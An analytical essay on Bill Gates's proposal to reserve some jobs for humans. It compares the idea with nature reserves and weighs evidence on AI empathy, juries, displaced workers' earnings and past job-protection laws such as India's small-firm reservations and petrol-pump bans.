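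In *Opportunities drive the global distribution of protected areas*, Baldi, Texeira and colleagues (2017) asked whether governments protect a balanced range of environments, places they particularly value, or whatever land they have the opportunity to protect. They concluded that opportunity drives the choice.

The matching risk is that governments will reserve jobs that nobody was about to automate. Gates's examples partly fit this pattern, since they include none of the office jobs he expects AI to reach first. The work he would reserve for humans, such as childcare and jury service, is probably much less exposed to automation than teaching and medicine, where he would allow AI. Construction work is a better choice, because he expects robots on building sites soon.

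The bias also makes reserves look more effective than they are, because a remote forest might have survived without legal protection. In other work, Joppa and Pfaff addressed this by comparing protected land with unprotected land that had similar features. According to *Forest Loss in Protected Areas and Intact Forest Landscapes*, which summarises the results, this reduced the measured effect of protection in 80% of countries, though protection still reduced the loss of natural land in 75% of them. To find out whether Human Reserved worked, a government would need a similar comparison, not just a count of people in reserved jobs, because many of them might have kept their jobs anyway.

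In some nature reserves, the law bans logging but no one enforces it. The equivalent for jobs is nominal compliance, where an employer keeps a person in the post while a machine does the work.

Protection can also move the damage elsewhere, which conservationists call leakage. Suppose two similar forests would each lose ten square kilometres of trees without protection. A government protects the first, and the loggers move to the second, which loses twenty. A researcher who compares the two will conclude that protection saved twenty square kilometres, although the total loss is unchanged. A hospital that has to keep its nurses might likewise automate its offices and kitchens faster to offset the cost, and firms might move reserved work abroad.

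Legal protection also does not always last. The Yosemite Act of 1890 protected nearly 1,200 square miles of California as wilderness, including the Hetch Hetchy valley. In 1906, soon after a fire devastated the city, San Francisco asked to dam the valley for its water supply, and it won after a seven-year fight. Gifford Pinchot, the country's leading forester, told Congress that preserving the valley was appealing in isolation but that the city's need was "overwhelming". A government short of caregivers or money could likewise argue that its needs outweigh the case for reserving jobs for humans.

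Banzhaf also mentions a tactical mistake by the valley's defenders, led by the naturalist John Muir. They argued that people could enjoy Yosemite for recreation, and supporters of the dam replied that a reservoir would offer more of it, with boating and fishing. Anyone who defends human caregivers as more patient or less prone to error takes the same risk, because the same argument would favor a machine that did better on those points.

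Finally, governments have created some reserves by evicting the people who lived there. Under Human Reserved, the people in a similar position would be those who already depend on machines, such as a patient who uses an AI counsellor because no human one is available. That patient would be worse off if a rule took away the AI counsellor without providing a human one.

### Strict protection and managed use

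The International Union for Conservation of Nature sorts protected areas into six categories. Categories I and II are the strictest, and higher-numbered categories allow more human intervention. Permanent reservation resembles the strictest categories, while mixed fields resemble the higher-numbered ones, in which people may use the land within limits. Phased reservation has no obvious counterpart, since governments don't normally create a park with a plan to build on it in stages.

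Joppa and Pfaff's results suggest that the less strict categories could achieve more than their status implies, because they are closer to roads and cities, where the threat is greater. Much of the recent growth in protected land was in these categories, but managers usually put less effort into protecting wildlife there. Mixed fields such as teaching and health care could have the same strengths and weaknesses. They employ many people whose work AI could change soon, so rules there could save more jobs than a ban on robot jurors. However, a rule that allows some automation is harder to enforce than one that allows none.

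When a government protects something before deciding what the protection is for, supporters can later disagree about its purpose, as happened with the early American forest reserves. Starting in 1891, the United States set aside about 13 million acres without settling how people could use them. Muir wanted the forests left wild, while Pinchot wanted to manage them for timber. They were allies until they had to make specific decisions, and in 1896 they sat on a committee that could not agree on a recommendation. Congress then declared that the reserves were for timber, along with sustainable mining and grazing.

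Supporters of Human Reserved could split in a similar way. People who want to protect human contact and people who want to protect wages can both support reserving elder care, but they could disagree about a robot that does the lifting and halves the staff. The first group might welcome it if the remaining caregivers had more time to talk, while the second would object to losing half the jobs. A law on a mixed field would therefore need to state whether it was meant to protect human contact or wages.

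### Where jobs differ from land

When asked what rattlesnakes were good for, Muir replied that they were "good for themselves", and people who love wilderness can say the same about a valley. That makes little sense for a job, which matters because of the person who does it and the people it serves. Workers, unlike land, also have plans of their own. Builders may hate their work and want to leave, and young people may spend years training for an occupation that exists only because of a law. Supporters can reply that reserving jobs restricts employers but leaves workers free to quit. That is a good reply if the government also pays for retraining, as Gates wants. Without retraining, the reserved job may be the only help a worker gets.

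Customers also pay for reserved jobs more directly than they pay for parks. With Gates's figures, keeping the worker costs an extra $10 an hour, or $19,000 over a year of fifty 38-hour weeks. But parks also make houses slightly more expensive by preventing timber from being cut. And taxpayers could cover the cost of reserved jobs, just as they pay for rangers.

A more serious problem is that Krutilla's argument for public action relies on a market failure. Nobody can charge everyone who values a canyon, so a private owner has too little reason to preserve it. But a family that values a human caregiver can hire one, if it has the money. Krutilla pointed to custom shops as evidence that markets can serve unusual tastes. I think this is the weakest part of the comparison, and it suggests that subsidies for poorer families might do more good than a ban on machines. The best reply is that other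 people also benefit when a family hires a caregiver. Each hire helps to sustain the training of caregivers for later families, and many people care about how strangers are treated when they are dying.

That reply raises the question of whose wishes should count more. Ann Bartuska asks this about public land in her introduction to Krutilla's article, comparing a local person who uses the land with someone 2,000 miles away who just likes to know it is there. In elder care, the local person corresponds to the patient. If a patient would rather have a machine help with washing, a distant voter's wish for human care is a poor reason to refuse that help.

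Human Reserved would keep machines out of some jobs by restricting employers, much as a nature reserve restricts developers. Both rules stop people from doing something profitable. But a park's boundary stays where it is, and a ranger can see a new road across it. The tasks that make up a job change every few years, so a government would have to keep redefining which work is reserved as well as enforcing the rule.

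## Reserving work because a human presence matters

To decide which work to reserve for people, a government needs to know what a person adds to a task that a machine could also do. For work reserved because a human presence matters, Gates illustrates this with two examples, his father's caregivers and a robot that could tell a patient about an incurable disease.

The caregivers are the weaker example. Gates writes that they always knew when his father was hungry, but a machine might acquire that skill by tracking meals, movements and facial expressions. The example is therefore better evidence that robots could not do the work than that they should not. Gates made a similar argument in an interview carried by the World Economic Forum (2017), where he called human empathy in elder care and teaching "still very, very unique", but that argument would no longer hold once machines could match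 it.

The robot delivering a diagnosis is a better case because Gates grants that it could do the job, but he doesn't say why it shouldn't. For a full argument, he would need to show roughly that even if a machine can match a person on every measured result, part of the value comes from a person doing the work and is lost when a machine takes over. He would also need to show that this loss outweighs the savings, and that employers would automate anyway unless a rule stopped them. His examples support the claim that something is lost, but he says very little about how much, or about why people who care couldn't simply choose a human.

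### What exactly would be lost

One possible answer is that patients prefer a person. This is a claim about what people want, so researchers can test it, and it will be true of only some patients. A teenager with an embarrassing infection, for example, may well prefer to hear about it from a machine.

Another answer is that the act means something different without a person. When a doctor says "I'm sorry", someone who will also die one day is acknowledging what is happening to the patient. A machine can produce the same words without anyone being sorry. This reason is separate from the patient's preference for a human. If a robot were so lifelike that the patient never found out, the patient would believe that preference had been met, but most people would say the hospital had cheated them. The distinction matters for someone with advanced dementia, who may not know whether a person or a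 machine is looking after them. If that person is still owed human care, preference alone cannot explain why.

The remaining reason to reserve work for people is that some decisions need a person who can be held accountable for them. This applies only loosely to delivering a diagnosis, since the doctor didn't decide that the patient would have the disease. It applies much better to jury service, which Gates raised with Axios.

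### Why a jury needs people

If machines should stay off juries even when they are more accurate, the reason must be about who is entitled to convict. Jurors aren't there to comfort anyone. A defendant might prefer a machine, especially one that acquitted more often, but courts don't let defendants choose whoever is most likely to acquit them.

Jurors are barely answerable for their verdicts in the ordinary sense. American jurors normally give no reasons, and the state cannot punish them for reaching the wrong conclusion. Judges are far more accountable, because they write opinions that higher courts can reverse. But either side in an American criminal trial can usually ask the court to poll the jury, and each juror must then say aloud whether the verdict is theirs. A company could pay compensation if its machine convicted the wrong person, but nobody at the company would have decided that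 this defendant was guilty.

The philosopher John Tasioulas offers a different reason, that there is solidarity in one human judging another, since both can reason about what they do. Jurors also live under the law they apply and could be defendants themselves. They can acquit someone who plainly broke a law they consider unjust. But all-white juries in the American South used that power to free white men who had killed black people. Anyone who defends human juries on these grounds has to accept some bad verdicts that a machine might have avoided.

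Some evidence suggests that the public cares about accountability separately from error. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) together predicted 91.4% of the variation in how acceptable the uses were, and each contributed to the prediction. If people objected to AI only because it might fail, risk and benefit should have been enough. The contribution of dishonesty also fits the idea that a machine's sympathy is a kind of pretence.

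*Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) covers six occupations, including judges, doctors, care workers and religious workers. According to a summary by Ethical Psychology (2026), the 10,000 participants were most afraid where they saw a mismatch between the psychological traits a job requires and those they thought AI could have. This suggests that some of the fear could fade if people came to see machines as sincere or warm, whether or not they were. The level and nature of the fear varied significantly between countries, which fits Gates's expectation that different countries will reserve different jobs.

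### Why better machines do not end the argument

Redmond Channel Partner calls the case for a human in the loop "a temporary argument", and a little arithmetic shows how it runs out. Let *p* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a checker catches, *L* the cost of an error and *w* the cost of checking one case. The checker is worth paying for only if

$$p \times c \times L > w$$

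Suppose each check costs $5, an error costs $1,000 and the checker catches 80% of errors. Checking saves an average of $16 per case if the machine is wrong 2% of the time, but only 80 cents if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Once the error rate falls below about 0.6%, checking costs more than it saves.

The value of having a person break bad news doesn't depend on the machine's error rate, so it stays the same even if that rate falls to zero. This is the difference between Human Reserved, at least on personal grounds, and a human in the loop, though the two may look identical from outside. A doctor who reads out a machine's diagnosis might be there to catch mistakes, which would be unnecessary if the machine were perfect, or because the patient deserves a person.

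People often mix the two kinds of reason. For example, some argue that a human should make medical or legal decisions because humans can explain themselves. This is a claim about results. Doctors asked to justify a diagnosis often appeal to instinct or experience, and if a machine someday gives clearer explanations, anyone who relied on this argument should favor letting the machine decide.

### Weizenbaum's refusal and Susskind's limits

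The idea that machines should not do some work, even if they are able to, is at least fifty years old. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues, who were working on a similar program, suggested that one computer system could treat several hundred patients an hour where therapists were scarce.

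Weizenbaum was appalled, and *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) is largely his explanation of why. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought the question itself obscene because it assumes that a computer with enough knowledge would be entitled to judge. He distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which draws on the experience of living as a human. He argued that some human functions should stay with people because "respect, understanding, and love are not technical problems".

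Weizenbaum's moral argument is close to Gates's "shouldn't", but has more of a reason behind it. Weizenbaum also argued from what computers lacked. He thought that a machine without a human body or upbringing would always be alien to human concerns, and that people should not give computers tasks requiring wisdom while nobody knew how to make them wise. The moral argument is stronger without these claims, because McCarthy, who reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly, could treat them as predictions that later machines might refute.

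Weizenbaum was also stricter than Gates. He rejected computer psychotherapy even though Colby had proposed it to address a shortage of therapists, while Gates treats mental health care as a mixed field. Weizenbaum mainly asked scientists to refuse to build certain things, whereas Gates assumes companies will build them and asks governments to limit their use.

The economist Daniel Susskind starts from Gates's premise. He supposes that machines can do every economically useful task more productively than people, and asks what work would remain for people. Some might remain because of comparative advantage. If Lionel Messi were also the world's fastest knitter, he would still do better to play football and leave the knitting to others. People might similarly keep the tasks where their disadvantage against machines is smallest. Susskind stresses that this work might not pay a living wage, and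 people would keep it for reasons unrelated to human presence.

Two of his other limits do. What he calls preference limits apply when customers want a person for reasons of beauty, achievement or empathy. Chess is his best example. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov hoped that the future lay in teams of humans and computers. Computers soon became so strong that it is unclear whether a human partner adds anything. But people still paid to see other people play well, and by 2022 human chess was more popular than at any time since 1972.

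Susskind distinguishes two kinds of empathy: understanding what someone feels and feeling it with them. He thinks machines often understand people's feelings better than other people do, but have made no progress on sharing them. Many jobs that seem to need empathy only need to produce a result. Most people who once discussed their tax returns with a sympathetic accountant wanted a completed return, whereas a dying person may want someone to feel something.

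Moral limits apply where people think a human ought to do the task, such as sentencing a criminal. Susskind doubts that preference limits or moral limits are entirely safe. Few people would still want a human doctor if the human got enough extra diagnoses wrong, so a big enough improvement in results should overcome most preferences. A moral limit survives such improvements only if it does not depend on results at all.

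By that test, Gates's personal grounds are less permanent than his word "forever" implies. His exception for Japan shows that he weighs human care against other results, so a good enough robot could in principle be the better choice even in a country with plenty of caregivers. An objection could support a reservation with no end date only if it holds regardless of the results, as the one to machine jurors perhaps does.

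### The jobs Americans would keep from machines

The best test of how many jobs people would reserve is a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School. They asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, with each person rating a sample. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a design that suits Gates's question unusually well. Participants rated each occupation once with current AI in mind, and again imagining AI that did the job better and more cheaply than humans. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI in a job is wrong whatever the benefits.

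Participants supported automating 30% of the occupations (about 280) with AI as it was, and 58% (about 545) with the superior AI. Only the AI's described performance and price had changed, so people had evidently objected to automating the additional jobs because the AI wasn't good enough.

Views barely changed on a much smaller group of occupations. Allwork.Space (2026), a news site about work, reported strong moral opposition to automating roughly 12% of occupations, or a little over 110, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. If this group doesn't overlap with the 58%, about 30% of occupations lie in between. People were not ready to hand those jobs over even to a superior machine, but they didn't find the idea repugnant.

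The 12% overlaps only partly with Gates's list. Childcare is on both. Therapists are among the occupations Americans most want to keep human, yet Gates would allow AI in mental health care under human direction. He has not proposed reserving the clergy, though he wants religious leaders to help shape the response to AI. The Harvard Business School AI Institute also mentions fraud examiners as a job where people morally object to AI even though it is capable. Fraud examiners don't provide comfort, but they can accuse someone of a crime, so this resistance looks more like the argument for human juries than the argument for human caregivers.

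The figure of 12% of occupations also does not necessarily mean 12% of jobs, because a few occupations employ millions of people and others employ a few thousand. The survey asked about whole occupations, too. Someone who is happy for AI to do most of a doctor's work might still be horrified by a robot telling a patient about a terminal illness, and a single rating for "doctor" would hide that. Even so, the survey gives more support to a small permanent reserve than to one approaching Gates's 40%, so most of that 40% would have to be justified on economic grounds.

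The answers concern imaginary machines, and people may react better or worse to a real one. Experiments on empathy come closer to measuring real reactions because participants read what the machine wrote.

### The same words with a different label

If a person's presence matters in itself, people should value a message more when they think a human wrote it, even if the words are the same. Researchers have tested this repeatedly.

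In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak of the University of Southern California asked people to describe a difficult situation they were dealing with. Each participant received a reply written by a person or by AI and labelled, correctly or incorrectly, as human or AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard and better understood, but people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and participants felt equally heard by humans and by AI, as *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes.

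*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Matan Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when told that a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and less from those that showed understanding, as Susskind's distinction would predict. Participants who suspected, without being prompted, that the supposed human had used AI also gave lower ratings.

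The effect is consistent but not large. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* tested three labels on medical advice in its first study, with 1,050 people, 350 for each label. Advice labelled as human scored 0.27 standard deviations higher for empathy than advice labelled as AI. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the human label would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The labels did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

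Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and AI scored no higher on empathy than advice labelled as AI alone. Gates assumes that in mixed fields, a doctor or counsellor who uses AI will preserve what patients value in a human, but in this study mentioning AI was enough to remove the human advantage. The study used written advice from strangers, though, and a patient who has known a doctor for years may be more forgiving.

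In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) studied whether people choose a human or an AI when they know which is which. Participants were given two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI". In the first two studies, they imagined painful situations, such as arriving to tell their father how much they cared and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a deck and read a reply that really came from that source. The first three studies had 152, 196 and 195 participants, and a fourth used experiences from participants' own lives.

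People chose humans significantly more often. Yet when they did choose AI, they rated its replies as better, more effective at making them feel heard, and even more effortful. Undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies in the first two studies, which might explain the lower ratings. In the third, Wenger and colleagues used human replies that prior researchers had selected for quality, including some by trained crisis responders. Participants still rated only the replies they had chosen, so people who disliked AI contributed few ratings of it. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning replies at random, and they also found that AI wrote better ones.

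People preferred the machine's work when nobody told them whose it was, but the experiments cannot settle whether the value of human presence is therefore an illusion. If sympathy means something only when someone feels it, the writer's identity is relevant, and people who change their rating on learning it are not making a mistake. The experiments do show that whatever people value in human authorship can be outweighed, at least in a short written message. None of them involved months of physical care, and many of the participants were students aged about 19. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) describe the wider research as conflicting on whether AI can support people as well as humans do.

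### The doctor on the video screen

A real case closely resembles Gates's robot example. In March 2019, Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease, was in intensive care at the Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California. His granddaughter was with him one evening when a machine rolled in with a doctor on its video screen. The doctor said that little could be done for Quintana's lungs and discussed giving him morphine for comfort. When the granddaughter mentioned hospice care at home, the doctor replied that Quintana might not make it home. He died within days, and his family told reporters that someone should have delivered the news in person.

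A human doctor made the judgement, spoke the words live, could take questions and was professionally responsible for the advice. If the law had simply reserved this conversation for humans, the hospital would have complied. The family must therefore have been objecting to the doctor's physical absence, not to a machine replacing the doctor's judgement.

Kaiser replied that the video visit followed earlier in-person conversations with doctors and was not used to deliver the original diagnosis. It also said that a nurse or another doctor is always in the room during such visits. If that was so here, having a trained person at the bedside wasn't enough for the family, who wanted the person who understood the news to be there with the patient.

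Part of the trouble was that Quintana was hard of hearing and the machine couldn't get round to his better ear, so his granddaughter had to repeat what the doctor said. Better equipment could have fixed that without satisfying the family. A year later, many families of Covid patients couldn't be in the room, so they said goodbye through a tablet and were often grateful to the nurse who held it. But the family in Fremont believed a doctor could have come, so the screen seemed to show how little the hospital cared.

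A rule protecting human presence therefore has to specify whether it requires human judgement or physical presence. Requiring human judgement would allow one doctor to give bad news by video to patients in twenty hospitals. Requiring physical presence would take far more doctors, and might leave a patient in a small rural hospital waiting until morning for news they were desperate to hear. The robot in Gates's example provides neither, so the example doesn't distinguish between them.

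### Whether people would pay for a human without a ban

The most serious objection to a rule, which also weakened the comparison with parks, is that people who value human service can buy it, as fans of human chess do. SHRM's *Automation, AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment* (2026), a report from the professional body for human resources staff, suggests that something similar happens in ordinary work. It estimates that 20% of American employment is already at least half automated, but that only 5.1% of employment is both that automated and free of non-technical barriers to replacing the worker. So about three-quarters of the heavily automated jobs have some such barrier, and the barriers the report discusses include clients' preferences. If customers already keep people employed by asking for them, a ban may be unnecessary.

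This objection doesn't apply to juries, because verdicts should not be bought. For care, it depends on who pays. At Gates's figures of $20 an hour for a worker and $10 for a robot, round-the-clock care costs about $175,000 a year with people and $87,000 with machines. Gates told Scientific American Custom Media that his family could afford excellent care during his father's 13 years with Alzheimer's, and that most families cannot. Often an insurer or a public programme pays, and it may choose the robot even if the patient strongly prefers a person.

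A family willing to pay for a human caregiver could still lose that option if enough other families choose robots. Suppose a local agency needs 20 clients to cover the cost of recruiting and training caregivers. If 85 of its 100 clients switch to robots, the agency closes, and the other 15 lose a service they were ready to buy. Each of the 85 made a reasonable decision without having to consider its effect on the 15.

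These replies show that markets can fail people who want human care, but not that a ban would help. A family that can't afford a caregiver today still couldn't afford one if the government banned robot caregivers. It would be better to guarantee that anyone receiving care or a diagnosis could ask for a person at no extra charge. That would cost public money, but unlike a ban, it would let patients who prefer the machine use it.

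A market in human service also works only if buyers can tell whether a human is providing it. Rubin and colleagues found that people valued a message less once they suspected AI had helped to write it. If companies can pass off a machine's sympathy as human, customers will learn to discount even genuine written sympathy, and fewer will pay extra for it. As long as people still preferred a human, honest labelling would be enough to protect that preference without reserving any jobs.

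People's preference for humans in these jobs may not last. Participants in the experiments by Wenger and colleagues avoided AI but liked what it wrote, which is how people often behave before they get used to a product. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* suggests that attitudes towards empathic AI may improve with familiarity. A generation that grew up talking to machines might see nothing odd in hearing a diagnosis from one. If preference is the only reason to reserve the work, that reason would then disappear, and it is hard to see why that would be a loss.

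Supporters of a reservation can reply that some preferences change for bad reasons. People may grow used to machines because human care has become rare or expensive, or because dealing with a machine takes less effort. Gates worries about AI companions for the second reason. He cites a study of more than 1,100 users by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, in which people with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and people whose use was more intense and personal felt worse. But lonely people may use chatbots more because they already feel bad, so the study does not establish that chatbots made them feel worse. A government would need better evidence of harm before denying people a machine they had come to prefer.

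## Reserving work because the workers cannot easily move

Few people care whether a person or a robot laid their bricks, so the arguments about patients and juries don't apply to bricklaying. Gates would sometimes reserve such work anyway, on economic grounds, because machines would otherwise displace many people "who can't easily change jobs", as ThePrint quotes from his essay. His example is a 55-year-old builder who would not find work in an elder care facility fulfilling.

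"Fulfilling" is a demanding standard. The builder might get the care job, do it well and still dislike it, but many 25-year-olds are in the same position, and Gates does not propose reserving work for them. The argument needs a reason specific to age, most obviously that an older worker has too little time left to recover the cost of starting again. Suppose retraining takes two years, costs $60,000 including lost wages, and then adds $5,000 a year to the worker's pay. The worker needs 12 years at the higher pay to recover the cost. With retirement at 67, someone who starts retraining at 25 has 40 years to benefit, while someone who starts at 55 has ten and ends up $10,000 worse off.

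This reason for protection lasts only until the worker retires, so it supports phased reservation rather than a permanent rule. Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Human reserved’* (2026) calls this part of the proposal "more provisional" and describes protection that lasts until the workforce catches up. But the 55-year-old will probably never catch up, so the protection ends when the people who need it retire.

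For that to happen, the government has to close the list of protected workers when it passes the law. If new recruits qualify too, an apprentice who joins at 20 will have the same claim at 55. A closed list does not protect young people, but they have the most time to train for something else.

### What long-serving workers lose

This argument for reserving building jobs depends on displaced builders taking a long time to earn as much as before. The standard evidence that displaced workers do comes from Pennsylvania. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, followed people who had worked for at least six years at a firm that shed 30% or more of its staff, and who left it between 1980 and 1986. They compared these people with others who kept their jobs, so their estimates of lost earnings include the pay rises that displaced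 workers missed.

Five years after leaving, the displaced workers were still losing about 25% of their 1979 earnings a year, and the gap had barely narrowed since the third year. Unemployment explained at most a quarter of the total loss, and the rest came from lower-paying jobs. Workers from mining and construction lost about as much as everyone else, 27% in the fifth year, though there were only 247 of them.

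Changing industry increased workers' losses, but less for people like Gates's builder than for factory workers. Manufacturing workers lost 17% if they found a job in their old industry and 38% if they left manufacturing altogether. Outside manufacturing, workers lost 21% if they returned to their old industry and 26% if they moved to a different non-manufacturing industry. Most of the loss outside manufacturing therefore came from losing the old job, and a builder who found another building job would probably have suffered much of it too.

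The Pennsylvania results give Gates little support on age. Workers born in the 1930s lost 26% in the fifth year, and those born in the 1950s lost 32%. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), the better-known version of the study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, says in its abstract that the losses depend "only slightly" on age and sex. But the study excluded anyone born before 1930, to avoid the complications of early retirement, so hardly anyone in the sample was as old as 55. It also excluded the quarter of long-serving leavers who had no later earnings in the state's records. Some had moved away, but others had probably stopped working. Including the whole group would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points.

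Age matters much more in a German study that covers the whole working life. In *Social Security and Life-Cycle Variation in the Cost of Job Loss*, Leenders and Wallenius (2025) looked at men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs from 2005 onwards. For men displaced at 30, earnings losses shrank from 32% after one year to 20% after five. For men displaced at 55, they shrank only from 46% to 41%. In their model, the pension system is a major cause of the losses of men displaced after 55, so part of the gap probably reflects when people retire and not just what employers will pay them.

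*The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023) finds the same pattern in Swedish records of workers whose workplaces closed. Older workers lost more at every level of schooling, and less educated workers lost more at every age. Yet within nearly every combination of age and schooling, a quarter of people lost more than 30% of their earnings in the short run and another quarter lost less than 15%. This variation is a problem for anyone who wants to write a rule based on age and schooling. The worst-hit tenth of all workers lost 46%, mainly because many of them stopped working, while the least affected tenth lost 6%.

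Age alone is therefore a poor guide to who needs help, and so is occupation alone. The best simple rule Athey and colleagues found using two characteristics gave priority to older workers in routine occupations. A law that reserved building work for people over 50 would protect many who would have coped without it, while doing nothing for a 58-year-old office clerk who needs help.

Current American figures are milder than Gates's example suggests. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) covers 3.3 million people who, between 2023 and 2025, lost jobs they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1% of them were working again. The figure was 67.4% for those who had lost jobs in construction, maintenance and natural resources, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement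 Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also found that 19.6% of displaced men aged 55 to 64 had left the labour force, down 17 percentage points from the previous survey.

Pay is the bigger worry. Among displaced workers in all occupations who had returned to full-time work, only about 49% earned as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. Similarly, *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found that lower hourly wages accounted for most of the earnings lost by workers displaced in Washington State during the Great Recession.

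How much a worker loses also depends on how many others are looking for work at the time. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) estimates that men lose an average of 1.4 years of their old earnings over their lifetimes if national unemployment is below 6% when they lose their jobs, and 2.8 years if it is above 8%. The estimates cover men under 50 who had been in the job for at least three years (NBER, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*). In Pennsylvania, workers displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982, when jobs there were scarce, had earnings losses of 34% in the fifth year, compared with 19% for those displaced in Philadelphia in 1985.

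If 1,000 workers are going to lose their jobs to machines whatever the government does, together they lose 2,800 years of earnings in a slump and 1,400 in a good labour market. Slowing automation could therefore help even the people it doesn't save from displacement. I think this is the best argument for phasing, and Gates doesn't make it explicitly. It only holds if slowing automation keeps national unemployment noticeably lower, which protecting late-career builders alone wouldn't do.

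### Factory closures and overdose deaths

When Gates links factory closures to opioid deaths, he is probably thinking of *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019). For the years 1999 to 2016, the paper compared 29 American manufacturing counties in areas where a car assembly plant closed with 83 in areas where the plants stayed open.

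Before the closures, overdose deaths were following similar trends in both groups of counties. Five years afterwards, the overdose death rate among adults aged 18 to 65 had risen by 8.6 per 100,000 more in the counties that lost a plant than in the other group, which the researchers describe as an 85% increase. Only ten local labour markets had a closure, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 to 14.6. The effect was much smaller and statistically insignificant in counties that depended less on manufacturing, as one would expect if the closures were responsible. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* describes several other studies as relatively strong evidence that a loss of work opportunities raises overdose deaths.

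So the evidence supports Gates reasonably well on the harm, but the people who died were not mainly people like his builder. Deaths rose most among white men aged 18 to 34, by 20.1 per 100,000, compared with 12.8 among white men aged 35 to 65. Death certificates don't record who had worked at the plant, and many of the younger men may never have had a job there. They may have lost the prospect of one instead. A reservation that kept 55-year-olds in work until they retired, while firms hired nobody new, would leave those young men with much the same prospects.

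The study also cannot separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income. If people died because their towns became poor, money could have saved many of them, but it would have helped much less if they died because they had nothing to do and nobody expected them anywhere.

### India's reserved products

Governments have reserved work before, and the largest attempt was India's. In 1967 the government listed 47 products that only small firms could make. The list grew to more than 800 products, including pickles, padlocks and wooden furniture. A firm counted as small if its investment in plant and machinery stayed below a cap. Larger firms that already made a listed product could continue, but could expand only if they exported much of their output. The government wanted to create jobs, since small workshops use more labour per unit of output.

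A cap on machinery is quite close to what Gates has in mind for building sites. The government was also slow to end the policy, taking most products off the list between 1997 and 2008 and removing the last 20 in 2015, after 48 years.

Because products came off the list at different times, the economists Leslie Martin, Shanthi Nataraj and Ann Harrison could measure the effect of removing them. In *In with the Big, Out with the Small* (2017), they found that employment and wages grew faster between 2000 and 2007 in the districts most exposed to the removals than in less exposed ones. New entrants, and existing firms that the cap had held back, drove the growth. The policy was meant to create jobs but had apparently been preventing them, and it had probably also raised costs, since firms could not grow large enough to produce cheaply.

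The finding weighs against reserving work as a way to increase total employment, but it doesn't show that every worker in the old workshops gained. Someone who had made padlocks for 30 years in a firm that closed may not have found a job in the new factory. The larger Indian firms also still needed people to run their machines. If robots eventually need hardly anyone to run them, removing a reservation on building work might lower house prices without creating many jobs for builders.

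### Petrol stations in New Jersey and Oregon

New Jersey banned drivers from filling their own tanks in 1949, and Oregon followed in 1951. Both states gave fire safety as the main reason, but as self-service spread elsewhere, the bans increasingly looked like a way to protect attendants' jobs. They probably did protect some, since Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump, using data on American petrol stations from 1977 to 1992.

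Economists have generally put the effect on prices at a few cents a gallon. At four cents, a driver who buys 500 gallons a year pays an extra $20, while a station that sells 1.2 million gallons collects $48,000, roughly enough for one full-time attendant. Drivers can easily overlook so small a cost, and for decades New Jersey's low petrol tax made it even harder to notice. The cost is small because an attendant, unlike a builder, serves many customers a day, which makes this the most tolerable form of Gates's "little inefficiency".

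Neither ban had an end date or was limited to the attendants already working. The attendants of 1949 retired long ago, and their successors took the job knowing that a law supported it. New Jersey still has its ban, and customers there have come to like the service, whatever they would have chosen when it began. In a 2022 Rutgers University poll, about three-quarters of residents said they preferred to have someone else pump their petrol.

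Oregon lifted its ban on self-service gas in stages. It allowed self-service at night in rural areas, then at all hours in small counties from 2018, and across the state in August 2023. Stations in the more populous counties still had to staff half of their pumps and charge the same price for full service and self-service. Station owners had pushed for the change because they couldn't find enough attendants. That shortage made the reform fairly painless, but Gates expects jobs to be scarce when his phased reservations end, so Oregon is not an encouraging precedent for his proposal.

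### Massage licences in South Korea

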